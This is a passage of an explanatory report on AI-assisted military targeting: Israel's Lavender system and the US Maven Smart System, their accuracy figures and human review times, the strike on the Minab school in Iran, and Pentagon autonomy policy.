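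Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both sides' accounts, software gathers information and a person then approves the target. The legal question is whether that person does any real analysis. The objection to relying on a score would be much weaker if every analyst followed the directives, but if B.'s 20 seconds were typical, nobody was verifying that the suspects were lawful targets.

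The IDF also argues that the tools protect civilians. It told the Washington Post that they had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Washington Post's investigation, carried by NZ Herald, drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It cited Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, who said that the IDF seemed to have accepted more civilian casualties than before, while the software made attacks faster.

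Both claims could be right. If a tool reduces the average number of civilians killed per strike from five to four, but the air force carries out 400 strikes instead of 100, total civilian deaths rise from 500 to 1,600. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the evidence pointed to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy, although outsiders could not fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

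### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Later disclosures have revealed more about the scale of the military's computing than about its errors. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found from internal company information that the IDF's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the October 2023 attack. By July 2024 the military had doubled the data it stored on Microsoft's servers to more than 13.6 petabytes. Col. Racheli Dembinsky, the military's senior information technology officer, credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The usage and storage figures do not show how much of the computing went into choosing targets.

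In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz obtained internal IDF documents about Server in the Sky, software that runs on drones. It detects and classifies possible targets in the drones' video and selects which information to send to commanders or troops. Haaretz reported that the military had used it extensively over Gaza. It is separate from the Gospel and Lavender, but it could supply the kind of data that target recommendations depend on.

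Officers have also described closer links between such systems. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Col. Rotem Bashi said that new technology in the 2026 campaign linked commanders and forces in the field to large volumes of intelligence. Israel and the United States were also sharing vast amounts of data. This should get information to pilots sooner, including any wrong addresses.

None of these disclosures includes the sample behind Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy. The IDF could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many people its staff checked, what threshold they used and what they accepted as proof of membership. It would also need to release the review times for actual strikes, because the sample would not show whether anyone examined the people Lavender listed later.

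## The Maven Smart System and strike planning in the United States

As far as outsiders know, the Israeli military uses some programs to find targets and another to plan air raids. The United States does much of both in one program, the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the American software company Palantir. The system combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on a map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or launcher could attack them. Officers choose the targets and approve the strikes.

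American forces used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. There is good evidence that it makes planning faster, but much less evidence about how often the targets are right.

### From drone video to strike planning

Project Maven started in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Kraus (2026) recounts its history in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. For an early demonstration, the Pentagon paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, who put Marine Col. Drew Cukor in charge of the project.

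Accounts of the first deployment differ. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the software went to the Middle East in December 2017 and within a week was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus describes a deployment to Somalia, where special operations troops considered the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

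Both figures could be correct, even for the same software. Suppose a model examines 1,000 patches of ground, 100 of which contain a vehicle, and correctly classifies 80 per cent of the patches with vehicles and 80 per cent of the empty ones. It finds 80 of the vehicles but also marks 180 empty patches as vehicles. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, yet 180 of its 260 detections, or 69 per cent, are wrong.

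Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir's display software then became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which specialises in rapid deployment, began testing it for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

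By March 2026 every regional American command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make it a permanent program with stable funding. The most detailed public description of the software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users, but this assumes that the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims.

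### One detection, step by step

The following example is invented, but it is modelled on the Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes and the Army exercises in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the research centre CSET.

A drone films a road, and a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around an object and labels it a tank. An analyst looks at the image and accepts or rejects the label, but nothing prompts the analyst to look for a second tank that the model missed.

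If the label is right, soldiers still have to decide whether the tank is a lawful target and how urgent it is. An officer then asks for ways to attack it. The system compares the nearby aircraft and launchers by time needed, distance and fuel. It finds a rocket launcher that could hit the tank in 4 minutes and a fighter that could arrive in 12. An armed drone is closer than the fighter but has too little fuel.

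A ranking by time puts the launcher first. The officer might still choose the fighter, because its crew could see whether the tank had moved next to a house. The request then goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the crew carries out the attack, and analysts use new images to assess the damage.

| Step | Software | Method | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks and labels an object | Trained vision model | Is the label right? |
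| Target selection | Brings together data on the target | Database; reportedly also a language model | Is it lawful and worth attacking? |
| Weapon selection | Ranks aircraft and launchers | Algorithm, details unpublished | Which one should attack? |
| Approval | Sends the request to the right people | Digital workflow | Should the attack go ahead? |
| Attack | Sends target data to the unit | Data link | The crew carries it out |
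| Assessment | Displays and stores the results | Images and database | What damage did it do? |

The table shows where people can intervene, but not how carefully they do it. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could reflect automation bias or a run of easy images. The number of wrong detections he accepted would help to show which, but Kraus doesn't report it.

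A target can also enter the system without a new detection. Before a planned campaign, officers load records of sites that analysts identified years earlier, and the vision model may play no part in choosing them. An old record can therefore reach a commander without anyone having checked a current image of the site.

### What is left of the expert system

The vision models learn from examples, so nobody writes a rule describing a tank. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. An officer who disagrees with a label can reject it, but there is no written rule to find and correct, as there was for a TATR user.

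Maven's weapon selection is closer to the older programs. Like Maven, KNOBS tested whether an aircraft could reach its target and ranked the acceptable choices. The Pentagon's demonstrations show which factors go into Maven's ranking, but not whether it uses written rules, a numerical optimiser or a trained model. The approval process certainly relies on explicit rules, since the system limits what each user can see based on their job and security clearance. TEMPLAR did something similar with its forms.

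Language models in Maven help users analyse documents and let them ask software assistants questions in ordinary English, according to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed. TEMPLAR's typed English commands had been too slow to be useful. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models could also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

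It is less clear whether language models help choose what to attack. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. CSIS describes a more modest legal task, helping staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. The Military Times account may be true, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published evidence to confirm it.

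The model is due to change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Another company's model might summarise or rank the same targets differently, so the Pentagon would have to repeat any tests it had done with Claude.

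### Accuracy depends on the place and the weather

The published accuracy figures come from different years and tasks, so they do not show a trend.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| First deployment, December 2017 | About 80% accuracy after a week |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Philippines, the same kind of models | 30% success |
| 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for people |

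The models performed differently in the Philippines than in Afghanistan because they had to pick out people against thick green jungle instead of yellow dust. They also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The last row comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that the corps's soldiers recognised tanks better than the software did and that the software's score fell below 30 per cent in snow.

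Military Times still quoted the figure of roughly 60 per cent in March 2026. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven was performing in the war with Iran.

Probasco found that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse. They worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Human review worked in this case, where the soldiers could compare the label with the picture in front of them. That is much easier than noticing that a ten-year-old database entry is out of date.

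In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first experiments in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The software did not necessarily cause the increase, because a change in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them could have had the same effect. Better recognition could still protect civilians by revealing people whom analysts had overlooked.

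### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers rehearsed the whole process, from finding possible targets to firing live rounds at practice targets. Software developers worked beside them and revised the system in 90-day cycles.

Probasco reported that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She deliberately left out operational details, so readers cannot tell what "performance" meant or whether it included the number of mistakes.

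The system probably does save labour, since staff used to copy data between separate systems by hand. But the 100-to-1 ratio compares an exercise with a war, and it leaves out the developers and the people who labelled the training images. At least 21 companies worked on the system.

Army leaders hoped that the system would eventually support 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If every decision needed two of them, each would have 36 seconds. That is enough time to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but not to find out who has been using a building.

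C4ISRNET reported in August 2024 that, according to an officer in the corps, passing on a target now took less than a minute. In a more recent exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, troops loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while it received target data through Maven, according to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. This tested whether a unit could receive data on the move, but did not test the data's accuracy.

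### The war with Iran

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. On 11 March Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wrote that AI tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* quotes his statement and cites media reports that Maven was a key part of the campaign.

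After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count that Newsmax cites. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day. These numbers are consistent, but they do not isolate Maven's contribution, because the number of targets hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets analysts prepared beforehand.

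They also do not measure success. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may not have been able to keep up.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Military Times had earlier reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

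Satellite images and public records indicate that the school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, and that by 2017 walls separated it from the compound. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although earlier news reports said a preliminary internal review had found it was probably responsible. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this attack and another, in Lamerd, were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a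 criminal conviction requires.

What is known about how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

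The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and playground markings had appeared. The images may have been older than reported, which would point to a failure to update the file. They may instead have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school, which would point to a failure to examine the file.

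Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began. None of these reports presents evidence that a vision model mistook the school for a military building, so Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks has little bearing on the case. But the software could still have contributed if officers checked less because they thought it was checking for them. TEMPLAR's display of bomb stocks had created a similar risk. It is still only an allegation that this happened with the Minab target.

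The Pentagon had also cut the staff who review plans for risks to civilians. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. If reviewing each of 1,000 targets took half an hour, one person working eight hours a day would need about 62 days, and ten people would need just over six. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site. A review seems likely to have helped, because the evidence was public and a reviewer would have been looking for civilians.

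After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some. The function is sensible, but it cannot compare a record with a warning stored in a system it has no access to, which is where the 2019 note was. It could also lead people to believe that checking is the software's job.

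The Pentagon's report would help settle who reviewed the site and what they saw. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft legislation in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

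### What Pentagon policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It says that designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. That phrase does not set a minimum review time or require a person to approve every target. The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software.

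The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". Planning software that recommends a target and leaves the firing to someone else appears to be exempt. But Gen. Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. His remark was not a legal ruling, but if the Pentagon took the same view, the directive's testing requirements would apply to Maven.

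Planning software is still subject to the laws of war and to the Pentagon's general policies on AI, including a 2021 memorandum on responsible use. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that Directive 3000.09 has no testing procedures specific to AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal from June 2026 to extend the directive to targeting and planning software, which suggests that the directive does not already clearly cover it.

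Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the White House had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in the autumn, so a revised version may change the 2023 requirements.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the revised doctrine, a person currently initiates each action. The doctrine envisages future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and states that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

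A Pentagon official responded that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This does not contradict the new chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But monitoring an action that a machine has already started is closer to being able to veto it than to consenting to it.
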